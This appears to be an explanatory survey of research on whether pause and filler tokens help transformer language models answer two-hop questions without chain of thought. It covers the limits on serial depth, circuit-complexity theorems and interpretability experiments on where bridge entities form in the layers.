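# Pause and filler tokens in two-hop question answering

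## Two-hop questions, and what pause and filler tokens are

A two-hop question requires two lookups, the second of which uses the result of the first. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", one must first find that John Lennon performed the song, then find who his spouse is. Language models do much better on such questions when they are allowed to write out the intermediate step. When they must answer immediately, they often fail, even if they can give each of the two facts correctly on its own.

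One proposed remedy is to put meaningless tokens, called pause or filler tokens, between the question and the answer. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or a piece of one. Pause and filler tokens contain no information about Lennon, but they make the model compute more before it answers. Whether that extra computation is the right kind depends on how a language model computes and what a second lookup requires.

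### Two lookups in a row

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) splits the Imagine question into two facts: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The first hop leads from Imagine to Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the result of the first lookup that the second lookup needs. The question describes him as "the performer of Imagine" without naming him. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls such a phrase a descriptive mention and contrasts the two-hop prompt that contains it with the one-hop prompt that names Lennon ("The spouse of John Lennon is").

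The bridge can also be a number. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives the example of the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. But a question that needs two facts is not always a two-hop question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) ask models for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a model can do both at the same time and then add the results.

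A model that has both facts may still get the answer wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write the two-hop question as g(f(x)), where f returns the performer and g returns the spouse. They use "compositionality gap", a term Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, for the share of cases in which a model gets f(x) right, and gets g right when given f(x) as input, but gets g(f(x)) wrong. A small Llama 3 model failed the combined question in 20% to 100% of the cases where it got each hop right separately, depending on the task.

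To collect such failures, Biran and colleagues first removed every query that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model already produced "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since a popular name or a strong association between the song and Lennon's widow would explain the answer without any chaining. From the rest, they selected the queries for which the model named Lennon as the performer and Ono as his spouse but missed the two-hop answer, which gave them between 202 and 595 cases for each of six models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a starker failure, in which models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they failed when asked for the birthday of the person's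 friend.

Part of the reason is that the two-hop question doesn't contain Lennon's name, while the one-hop prompt and texts about his marriage do. The model has to start the second lookup from an internal representation of Lennon that it formed partway through its computation, and training on single facts does little to prepare it for that. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures of small transformers they trained from scratch on invented facts to this mismatch.

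A correct answer does not prove that the model did two lookups. When Khandelwal and Pavlick asked for the birth year of a film's director, they usually could not find any trace of the director inside the model, even when the year was right. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year.

### The forward pass as a grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's computation, called its forward pass, is easiest to picture as a grid. Each column is a position, meaning one token's place in the sequence, and each row is a layer, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Every layer computes one hidden vector, a long list of numbers, at each position. If each word of the Imagine question is one token and the question mark is another, the question takes up ten columns. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language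 Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, in which the question would fill a grid of 480 vectors.

Each layer adds two things to the vector it receives. Leaving out some details of normalisation, Geva and colleagues write the vector at position *i* after layer ℓ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of the attention block and *m* is the output of the feed-forward block (also called the MLP). The running sum up one column is the residual stream. The attention block takes in the previous layer's output vectors, and a mask limits it to the current position and those before it. It is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It behaves much like a store of facts, in which a vector that represents a subject retrieves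 information associated with that subject.

So information in the grid can travel only upward and to the right. The model converts the vector at the top of the last column into a probability for every possible next token. The chosen token then joins the sequence as a new column, and the model computes again to get the token after it.

Geva and colleagues traced a single lookup through this grid with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple". In the lower layers, feed-forward blocks add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the enriched vector decodes to words such as "football", "NFL" and "retired". The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position, and in the upper layers attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. The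 study used two older models and prompts that those models completed correctly, and it found extraction by attention heads in about 70% of the predictions. It describes the usual route well, but there are probably others.

A two-hop question needs two lookups. In the Imagine question, the word "spouse" comes before the song's title, so nothing in the column for "spouse" can refer to Lennon. The first hop can happen no earlier than the column for "Imagine", and it takes several layers. The second hop needs the result of the first, so it has to run in higher layers, in that column or a later one. Biran and colleagues suspect that the second hop often starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs.

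### Four ways to put the same question

Experiments on extra tokens compare up to four conditions, which differ in what comes between the question and the answer. The question is the same in all of them, and the model always generates the answer itself.

| Condition | Between question and answer | Who produces it | Does it carry information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Nothing, or only a cue such as "Answer:" | The experimenter | No |
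| Filler tokens | ". . . . ." or "1 2 3 4 5" | Usually the experimenter, sometimes the model | No |
| Pause tokens | Copies of one special token | The experimenter, after training with that token | Nothing about this question |
| Chain of thought | "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon." | The model | Yes, it names the bridge entity |

In the **immediate-answer** condition, which is the baseline, the model must answer without writing any reasoning. This takes some effort to enforce because recent models reason in writing unless prevented. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tells the model to answer immediately with no explanation, shows it ten solved examples in the same format and, where the provider allows it, starts the model's reply with "Answer:". Brauer and colleagues insert an empty reasoning section into the reply of Kimi K2.5, a model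 trained to reason, so that the answer has to come next. Accuracy in this condition is called no-CoT accuracy (CoT is short for chain of thought).

A **filler token** is an ordinary token with no bearing on the question. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, use rows of dots. Brauer and colleagues put dots, counting numbers or the alphabet between the question and "Answer:". Greenblatt uses numbers, which he tells the model are there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering", and also tries lorem ipsum. Counting to 300 may produce more than 300 tokens; in the tokenisation that Brauer and colleagues describe, a number is two tokens and a dot with its space is one.

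The model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5 to do this in 71% of attempts by giving it examples and telling it not to reason in words. The dots are still filler because they would look the same for any question. Repeating the question is a borderline case. The second copy adds no facts, but its words are relevant to the question, and every position in it can draw on the whole first copy. Pfau and colleagues count repetition as filler, while Greenblatt tests it separately.

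**Pause tokens.** In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) add a new token to the vocabulary, with its own learned embedding (the vector with which a token enters the bottom layer). This adds 1,024 parameters to their one-billion-parameter model, about a millionth of the total. During pretraining, they insert pause tokens at random positions in the text, making up 10% of the sequence length, and do not train the model to predict them. For a particular task, they then place 10 or 50 pause tokens after the question and ignore the model's output until the last one. The embedding is the same for every question, so it cannot contain a hint about Lennon. But training can make it a signal that an answer is due and that there are extra positions in which to compute it, whereas a dot already has other uses in ordinary text.

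In **chain of thought**, the model writes intermediate reasoning and then reads it back. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name enters the grid at the bottom layer like any other text, and the model has all its layers available for the one-hop question that remains. Unlike filler, the written token depends on what the model has just computed, so a result from the top of one column goes back in at the bottom of the next. Dots don't carry a result back this way, even when the model writes them itself.

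### Why the filler comes after the question

Filler has to come after the question because the attention mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. A dot before the question can attend only to what precedes it, perhaps an instruction and some solved examples. Its vectors are the same whether the question is about "Imagine" or the capital of Haryana, so the model can't use that dot to work on the question. A dot after the question can attend to all of it, and the answer position can attend to the dot. Brauer and colleagues tried both placements and saw improvement only with filler after the question.

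Goyal and colleagues also found that pause tokens mostly work better after the input than before it. This supports the argument from the mask less than it seems to, because their fine-tuned models attend to the input in both directions, so even a token at the front can draw on the question. In a standard model, which reads in one direction, a token at the front can at most hold something useful for all questions. Earlier work had put dummy tokens at the front to serve as memory.

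### Width and serial depth

Extra tokens might give a model two things. One is width, the amount of computation it can do in parallel in one layer, which grows with the number of positions. Goyal and colleagues describe a model that has received K tokens as working with K vectors per layer, which M pause tokens raise to K + M. With 100 dots after the Imagine question, the grid in the 48-layer model grows from 480 vectors to 5,280.

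The other is serial depth, the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. The question about the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon needs width, because the two lookups can run in parallel. The Imagine question needs depth. Chain of thought adds depth, since each written token starts another pass through the layers. Dots make the grid wider but leave it 48 layers high, and Pfau and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that filler cannot extend a transformer beyond problems that parallel computation can solve. The blog post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* describes the contrast as enlarging layers versus adding layers.

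Width can sometimes substitute for depth, however. The same post notes that a program of the form "find x, then do whatever x requires" can become "do it for every likely x at once, and throw most of the results away". For the Imagine question, a model might look up the spouses of several likely performers at different filler positions while the first hop is still under way, then keep the one that fits. This is practical for four candidates but not for ten thousand. A reader's reply to the post suggests a less wasteful possibility, in which a model shares the work across more positions and so might finish one step in fewer layers, leaving more layers for the next.

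Neither possibility implies that real models do this. Before running their experiments, Goyal and colleagues thought it just as possible that a model would ignore the extra tokens, or that so many empty tokens would obscure the question and make the answers worse.

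## Theory: what extra positions can and cannot compute

### The depth limit

Information in the grid can move to the right only while it moves up, because an attention block never reads a vector from its own layer. If layer 9 produces something useful in the column for "Imagine", any later column can use it in layer 10, however far away it is.

This determines the serial depth of the whole computation. Let D(i, ℓ) be the length of the longest chain of layer computations that ends in the vector at position *i* after layer ℓ. A token that the experimenter supplies enters at the bottom with D(i, 0) = 0, because its embedding does not depend on anything the model has computed. Each layer then adds one step to the longest chain below it:

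$$D(i,\ell) = 1 + \max_{j \le i} D(j,\ell-1)$$

In a model with L layers, the longest chain of computation leading to the final output at any position is L layers, however many positions there are. In a 32-layer model, the longest chain from the question to the answer is therefore 32 layers, whether there are no filler tokens between them or 100.

Filler multiplies the number of routes information can take. This model has 32 routes between two neighbouring columns, one for each layer in which information can cross over. Putting 100 dots between the two columns raises the number to about 10³⁰, but every route still passes through 32 layers.

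Chain of thought changes the starting value. A token that the model has written enters at the bottom with the computation that chose it already behind it:

$$D(i+1,0) = D(i,L)$$

A model with L layers produces its first reasoning token after one pass of L layers over the question. Each reasoning token it reads back in adds another L layers, so after *n* tokens the answer can depend on a chain of L(n + 1) sequential layers. With 32 layers and 10 reasoning tokens, the chain is 32 × 11 = 352 layers long.

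This figure is an upper limit. Only the choice of a token passes from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries less than 17 bits. A model that writes "John Lennon" uses those bits to carry useful information forward, but if it writes ten dots instead, the longest useful chain is back to 32 layers.

Goyal and colleagues state this limit in an appendix headed "Pause tokens do not add sequential compute". They estimate the depth of chain of thought at roughly M·L for M reasoning tokens and L layers, leaving out the first pass over the question. They also point out that, with enough parallel hardware, pause tokens add little to the time needed to answer, whereas extra layers add time in proportion to their number and chain of thought adds time with every token.

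Goyal and colleagues estimate that in a 24-layer model with a 100-token prompt, ten pause tokens take about as much arithmetic as two additional layers. They think the pause tokens are the better use of that arithmetic for reading comprehension. For a two-hop question, the layers could easily be better, since only they would add serial steps.

### What width is good for

Extra positions help when a task consists of many independent operations. Goyal and colleagues prove this for a two-layer transformer under the strong assumptions that each position can carry out one operation per layer and each vector can hold one result. In one of their examples, a model answering a multiple-choice question must compare every choice with every piece of evidence. Five choices and twelve pieces of evidence require 60 comparisons. If each choice and each piece of evidence were a single token, the 17 positions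 could make only 17 comparisons in one layer, and 43 pause tokens could make the rest. The attention block needs enough parameters to give every position a different pair. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends mostly on its assumptions.

Pfau and colleagues describe the tasks suited to filler tokens by their quantifier depth, which is the number of logical quantifiers (phrases such as "there is" or "for every") nested inside one another. Their main example, 3SUM, has depth three because the task is to decide whether there is a first, a second and a third tuple in a list of number tuples that add up to zero (modulo 10). They argue that *n*ᵏ filler tokens are enough to express a problem of quantifier depth *k* on an input of length *n*, because each filler token can check one combination of values. This requires positional encodings (the signals that mark each token's place)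 from which the model can determine which combination each filler token should check. They are not sure that standard encodings allow this in general.

3SUM can be solved with one dot per pair of items instead of one per triple, and small models were later trained to do it this way. Each dot adds up its pair, and the next layer looks for a third item that cancels the sum. A list of 12 items has 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so 66 dots are enough.

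The scheme works because each dot's pair can be fixed in advance. Pfau and colleagues contrast it with what they call instance-adaptive computation, in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one. They consider this kind of computation incompatible with filler. Answering a two-hop question in the obvious way is instance-adaptive.

### Filler and circuit classes

Complexity theory makes the contrast between width and depth exact, but only for problems whose inputs can grow without limit. It compares a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

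**TC⁰** is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. Constant depth means the number of gate layers stays the same as the input gets longer. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A threshold gate checks whether the number of its active inputs exceeds some value. Circuits for the smaller class **AC⁰** use only AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

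Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than log *n*. Pfau and colleagues observe that this still holds with filler, as long as the number of filler tokens is polynomial in *n*. For example, if the circuit has *n*³ gates and filler lengthens the input from *n* to *n*² tokens, the new circuit has *n*⁶ gates, which is still polynomial, and the same depth. So filler cannot take the transformer outside TC⁰. Under standard conjectures, that rules out problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which a long enough chain of thought can solve.

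Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that filler lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰, which had been an open question. They write a problem as a logical formula with *k* variables and add *n*ᵏ blank tokens, one for each way of assigning input positions to the variables. In each layer, every blank token evaluates one more level of the formula for its own assignment. The number of variables therefore sets the number of blank tokens. Even in this theorem, which gives filler its greatest power, a more deeply nested formula needs more layers.

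The proof assumes an idealised form of attention in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring positions and averages them if they tie. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with filler, models using either kind of attention can solve the same classes of problems. These classes depend on the precision of the numbers and the number of layers, but not on the length of the hidden vectors, provided that each position has enough bits to tell the input positions apart. However, the softmax models need an attention setting that depends on the input length, and it is unclear whether one fixed model could do the same for all lengths.

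London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that pause tokens let constant-depth transformers with constant precision solve more problems. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of the input length *n* can simulate a transformer of this kind that has no pause tokens, but some problems in AC⁰ require larger circuits. With polynomially many pause tokens, the transformer can solve every problem in AC⁰. Each pause token represents one gate or one wire, and two transformer layers compute one layer of gates.

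This result assumes that the model for each input length can be unrelated to the models for other lengths. If a simple procedure has to construct all of them, the proof covers only models of some fixed depth and requires a quasi-polynomial number of pause tokens, 2 to the power (log *n*)ᶜ. For a 100-token input and *c* = 2, that is about 19 trillion. London and Kanade could not prove a strict gain for models whose precision grows with log *n*, because that would require lower bounds on threshold circuits that nobody has yet found.

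Merrill and Sabharwal also consider looping, in which the model runs a block of layers several times before it answers. If the number of repetitions grows as (log *n*)ᵈ, a transformer with filler solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, a class whose circuits can also grow in depth as (log *n*)ᵈ. They describe filler as adding width to the circuit and looping as adding depth.

| Precision of the numbers | No filler | Polynomially many filler tokens | Filler, and a block repeated about (log *n*)ᵈ times |
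|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Less than AC⁰ | AC⁰ | ACᵈ |
| Growing with log *n* | Within TC⁰, perhaps all of it | TC⁰ | TCᵈ |

### Why the classes do not settle the two-hop case

TC⁰ excludes problems in which the number of necessary steps grows with the input. A two-hop question needs two lookups however long the prompt is, so it fits easily into constant depth. TC⁰ doesn't distinguish a 12-layer model from a 120-layer one, since both depths are constant.

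A result by London and Kanade comes closer. They prove that for any number of layers, there is a larger number at which a constant-precision model with polynomially many pause tokens can solve problems that the shallower model cannot, even with any polynomial number of pause tokens. Extra pause tokens therefore can't always replace extra layers. But the proof relies on specially constructed functions, and it does not imply that two-hop lookup needs the additional layers.

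In principle, a model could answer a two-hop question in one step by storing the combined fact, such as that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono. But this would require storing many more facts. With a million entities and ten relations, there are about 10 million single facts but about 100 million two-hop combinations.

A real model is limited mainly by how many layers it has and which of them store its facts. Suppose a 32-layer model has identified Lennon by layer 20, but its feed-forward blocks store facts about marriages in layers 8 to 18. None of the twelve remaining layers holds the fact it needs. Adding dots after the question does not help, because every position uses the same weights at a given layer, and a dot can receive Lennon's name in layer 21 at the earliest, when it is already past layers 8 to 18. If the model writes "Lennon", the name is processed from the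 first layer and passes through the layers that store the marriage facts.

### Composing facts that are in the prompt

Another group of theorems deals with composition directly, although the facts are in the prompt rather than the weights. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) begins with a question about the birthday of Chopin's father, where the prompt states who the father was and when he was born. In the general version, the prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* people, and asks for the profession of one person's mother.

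They prove that a single attention layer can't do this reliably once the lists are long enough. The layer has *H* heads, each of which produces a weighted average of *d* numbers at the query's position, with *p* bits per number. The list of professions contributes *d* numbers to the sum in each head, and one more to the total by which the head divides. Altogether, then, H(d + 1)p bits about professions reach the query. Describing the whole list takes *n* log *n* bits (with logarithms to base 2). A shorter message would be enough if it could concentrate on the right mother, but a single layer reads both lists at the same time, and nothing in the list of professions shows which mother the question is about. The layer must therefore fail on some inputs whenever

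$$n \log n > H(d+1)p$$

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 66,048, and the theorem applies at about 5,300 people or more. At 10,000 people, the layer would answer wrongly at least 17% of the time, averaged over all possible lists and questions. Filler does not help, because with only one layer the dots enter the average unchanged and contain no information about either list.

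Peng and colleagues only suspect that the weakness carries over to real models, which have many layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a version for any fixed number of layers and, unlike most results on deep transformers, doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. To compose L functions in sequence, a model with L layers that reads in one direction must grow as a power of the prompt length. A very small model with L + 1 layers is enough, and so is a one-layer model that writes a chain of thought of L steps.

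As a limit on language models the theorem has almost no force, because it applies only when H·d·p is at most

$$n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With the 32 heads, 128 numbers and 16 bits of the previous example, the product is 65,536, so the prompt would have to be longer than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens for the theorem to rule anything out. Even if two hops required three layers, a model with dozens of layers would have enough.

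The theorem also does not rule out a benefit from filler. Its proof divides the prompt into parts that exchange messages, and each part's capacity grows with its number of tokens. The proof requires the final part, which contains the query, to be much shorter than the earlier parts. A long row of dots after the question would violate this condition.

Filler may even save layers here when the chain is long. Chen and colleagues note that a transformer that reads in both directions can compose L functions with a number of layers proportional to log L. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model that reads in one direction can imitate one that reads in both, with the same number of layers, if it has one block of filler per layer, each as long as the input. Each position in a block can draw on the whole input through the previous block. A 32-layer model would need 320 filler tokens for the ten-token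 Imagine question. The two results use somewhat different models of attention, so together they suggest that filler can save layers but do not prove it.

Log L layers can be enough because a model can use a method called repeated doubling. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study it with a task in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, takes the token that followed it, and repeats this *k* times. A model that does one hop per layer needs *k* + 1 layers, including a preparatory layer that links each token with its predecessor. Doubling takes fewer layers because all positions can follow their links at the same time. After one round, each position holds the result of one hop. In the next round, it reads the result held at the position it reached, which gives it the result of two hops, and later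 rounds extend this to four, then eight. This method needs ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, and transformers they trained on the task showed the same dependence on depth. Their proof that fewer layers are not enough relies on a conjecture about parallel computing.

For 16 hops, doubling takes 6 layers, while going one hop at a time takes 17. For four hops, doubling takes 4 layers instead of 5. For two hops, both methods take 3 layers, because the first doubling is the same step as the second hop.

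Doubling also needs a separate position for each link of the chain. If the prompt contains the sentence "John Lennon was married to Yoko Ono", the positions in that sentence can connect the two names while the positions in another sentence connect Lennon with "Imagine". When the facts are stored in the weights and the prompt contains only the question, there is no position for Lennon.

### How width could stand in for depth

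Filler could provide the missing columns. Suppose that a model has 20 layers and that each lookup takes 12. Two lookups in a row take 24 layers, which is too many. Now ask this model for the capital of the country that contains Machu Picchu, and put 200 filler tokens after the question, one for each country in the world. While the first hop is under way, the filler positions could carry out the second hop for every country it might lead to:

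| Layers | Answer position | Filler position for Peru | Filler position for Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Finds the country: Peru | Finds the capital of Peru: Lima | Finds the capital of Norway: Oslo |
| 13 | Attends to the filler position that matches Peru and receives "Lima" | | |
| 14–20 | Free | | |

The whole computation takes about 13 layers. It may take one more if the first hop ends at a question position, since the country's name must then be copied to the answer position before it can be used as a search key. The method also lets the second lookup use whichever layers store the facts about capitals, because the filler position for Peru processes Peru from the first layer.

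The numbers in this illustration are invented, and no one has observed this mechanism in a model. Identical dots differ only in their position, so the model would have to have learned that the 57th dot stands for Peru and the 58th for Norway. Counting numbers would make this easier because each is a different token, but ordinary text doesn't teach a model to associate 57 with Peru. The computation at the filler positions also depends on whether the question asks for capitals or currencies, which is another reason these positions must come after the question.

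Whether the method is practical depends on the number of candidates. With a ten-token question and 200 countries, the grid has 210 columns, 21 times as many as the question alone. But a song's performer could be any of perhaps a million people, so the grid for the Imagine question would need about a million columns. Even if each column could handle 100 people at once, the grid would need 10,000 columns.

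With a million candidates, the difficulty is the computation needed for a million lookups, all but one of them useless, rather than picking out the right column at the end. Softmax attention gives each candidate weight in proportion to the exponential of its score, so to place 99% of its weight on one of 200 candidates, a head must score the match about 10 points above the others. For a million candidates, the lead must be about 18 points.

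A model could reduce the number of lookups by narrowing down the candidates first. The lower layers might establish that the performer was a British rock musician of the 1970s, and the filler positions could then look up the spouses of a few dozen people. But the narrowing also takes layers. If the second lookup takes 12 layers and the final selection takes one, the shortlist has to be ready by layer 7. The second lookup then begins in layer 8, which again raises the problem of whether the facts about marriages are stored in the layers where that lookup happens.

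Longer chains would benefit more than two-hop questions. With three hops, a model could look up the second and third hops for all candidates while it works on the first, then make two selections in sequence. This takes about 14 layers, compared with 36 for three sequential lookups. If both intermediate results come from short lists, it needs only twice as many filler positions as a two-hop question.

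Ordinary tokens may already work this way when a text names the candidates. A commenter on *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* imagines a prompt that lists Paris, Washington and London and then asks which country the second city is in. The commenter suggests that the model has probably looked up every city's country before the question comes, and only has to select one. They expect models to do much worse if they also have to produce the list of cities internally.

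Splitting a single lookup across positions so that it takes fewer layers is a less wasteful use of width, and it could also be enough for this model. If each lookup took 10 layers instead of 12, two in a row would just fit into 20 layers. This works only if parts of a lookup can run in parallel, and the second lookup would still have to rely on facts stored in the model's upper ten layers.

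## Inside the model: why two-hop questions fail in a single pass

A 32-layer model has room for two lookups of 12 layers each if the layers after the first lookup contain the second fact. To test whether real models meet this condition, researchers have read the hidden vectors of models that fail two-hop questions, moved those vectors between layers, and taught models invented facts to see which facts they could combine.

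### Where the two hops happen

Biran and colleagues searched for the bridge and the answer inside six Llama and Pythia models. They used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden vector from the question into a second prompt. That prompt contains examples such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder. The copied vector replaces the placeholder's vector, and the model continues the text. If it then describes John Lennon, the copied vector held enough information to identify him.

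The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", so the answer has to appear in the column for the last word, "is". Three of the six models gave these results, where each layer is the average first layer at which the method found the name:

| Model | Two-hop answer | Bridge found at "Imagine" | Answer found at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Right | 46% of cases, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
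| | Wrong | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | Right | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| | Wrong | 57%, layer 29.2 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | Right | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| | Wrong | 78%, layer 4.9 | 65%, layer 13.6 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared in earlier layers than the answer. In four of them, it appeared in later layers when the model failed than when it succeeded, and in Llama 3 8B the difference was three layers. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 13B showed no delay, so a delayed bridge can't explain every failure.

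Biran and colleagues also looked for when information moves from "Imagine" to the last word. Their main test blocked attention between the two columns in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they first detected the transfer at about layer 10, just after the bridge had formed. When it answered wrongly, they first detected it at about layer 7, well before the bridge appeared at layer 12, so the information seems to have reached the last column too early. However, the test was looser for wrong answers, because any change in the answer counted as a transfer, and blocking the song's title alone might cause such a change.

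Even when a model gave the wrong answer, Patchscopes found the right one at the last word in 33% to 65% of cases, depending on the model (last column of the table). Some failures may therefore happen after the second lookup, when other information outweighs its result. But these percentages could be too high, because the researchers tried inserting each vector at every layer of the second prompt. A vector from layer 20 that enters at layer 2 passes through many additional layers, where the model might finish a lookup it had not finished before.

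### Feeding a late vector back into an early layer

The same idea gave Biran and colleagues a test of whether failing models lack layers. They ran a question once and recorded the vector at one position after layer *s*. Then they ran the question again, put the recorded vector in the same position at a lower layer *t*, and let the model continue from there. They call this back-patching. In a model with L layers, it lengthens the longest chain of computation to

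$$L + (s - t)$$

If the vector goes from layer 20 back to layer 5 in a 32-layer model, the chain is 47 layers long. The model can then use the weights of layers 6 to 20 a second time, though it gains no new facts and needs no training.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 70B, moving the vector at "Imagine" corrected 57%, and moving the one at the last word corrected 58%. At "Imagine", the most successful vectors came from low layers, which suggests that the first lookup needed more time. At the last word, they came from high layers and worked best when the researchers moved them back to low ones, where the model could use facts that its upper layers might not contain.

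These percentages are upper bounds, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of *s* and *t* produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. Some corrections may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which combination to use. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions and that chain of thought would work far better.

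Still, a third or more of the failures disappeared when back-patching let the model run its own layers again, so in those cases it had the necessary facts but could not apply them in one pass. The test can't show whether the model had too few layers or lacked the facts in its upper layers, because back-patching fixes both problems. Filler tokens, which add no serial steps, fix neither directly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the failure rates may not hold for newer models, though the mechanism may.

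### Does the second hop wait for the first?

Later results cast doubt on the idea that the model resolves the hops one after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J-6B, on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine") only at layer 5.6. If the model resolved the hops strictly in order, it would have to produce the first bridge before the final answer.

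Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions, and that attention in the upper layers then extracts the one that fits. In this account, a step-by-step chain is only the most likely of several routes. They tested whether the early recall matters by replacing activations near the end of the question with corrupted ones. In GPT-J, corrupting lower-layer activations near the end hurt the answer more than corrupting activations at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Llama 3 8B depended mostly on the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to have relied more on something like an early guess.

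Guessing could plausibly explain the inversion. A question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, so a model may have the right one among its candidates before it has traced either hop. Patchscopes shows that a name can be read from a vector, but not how it got there.

For two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues found the same order as Biran and colleagues, with no inversion. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the subject at layer 4.6, and the answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues also identify a source of failure beyond a simple lack of layers. Llama 3 8B missed 420 of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it had learned both facts. They trace such failures in multi-hop questions to weak recall of the later facts in the lower layers and weak extraction in the upper ones.

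### New facts that a model can recite but not combine

A model that correctly answers a two-hop question about real people may have seen the combined fact in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they continued training the finished models on a small, specialised set of examples.

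For 450 triplets, the training data demonstrated the whole task. It contained both single facts, the two-hop question with written reasoning, and the two-hop question with an immediate answer. For the other 243 triplets, it contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. With 30 wordings of each question, this came to

$$450 \times 4 \times 30 + 243 \times 2 \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

examples. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the 243 held-out triplets. A model that had learned from the demonstrations how to chain facts should have passed.

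All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could combine them when they reasoned in writing, but without chain of thought their accuracy stayed at chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

### Why storage order is not enough

A model that stores the birthplace in lower layers than the marriage identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if facts are spread evenly over the layers, the marriage will come before the birthplace about half the time. If storage order were the only problem, the model should answer about 50% of the questions correctly, or more if it stores some facts in several places. The observed accuracy was near zero.

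The 50% figure assumes that a lookup takes almost no layers, and longer lookups lower it. If each lookup occupies 8 of 32 layers and can start anywhere it fits, the second starts after the first has ended in about 24% of cases. The argument would fail only if fine-tuning put all the new facts into the same few layers. This is possible, since earlier work found facts concentrated in small groups of neighbouring layers.

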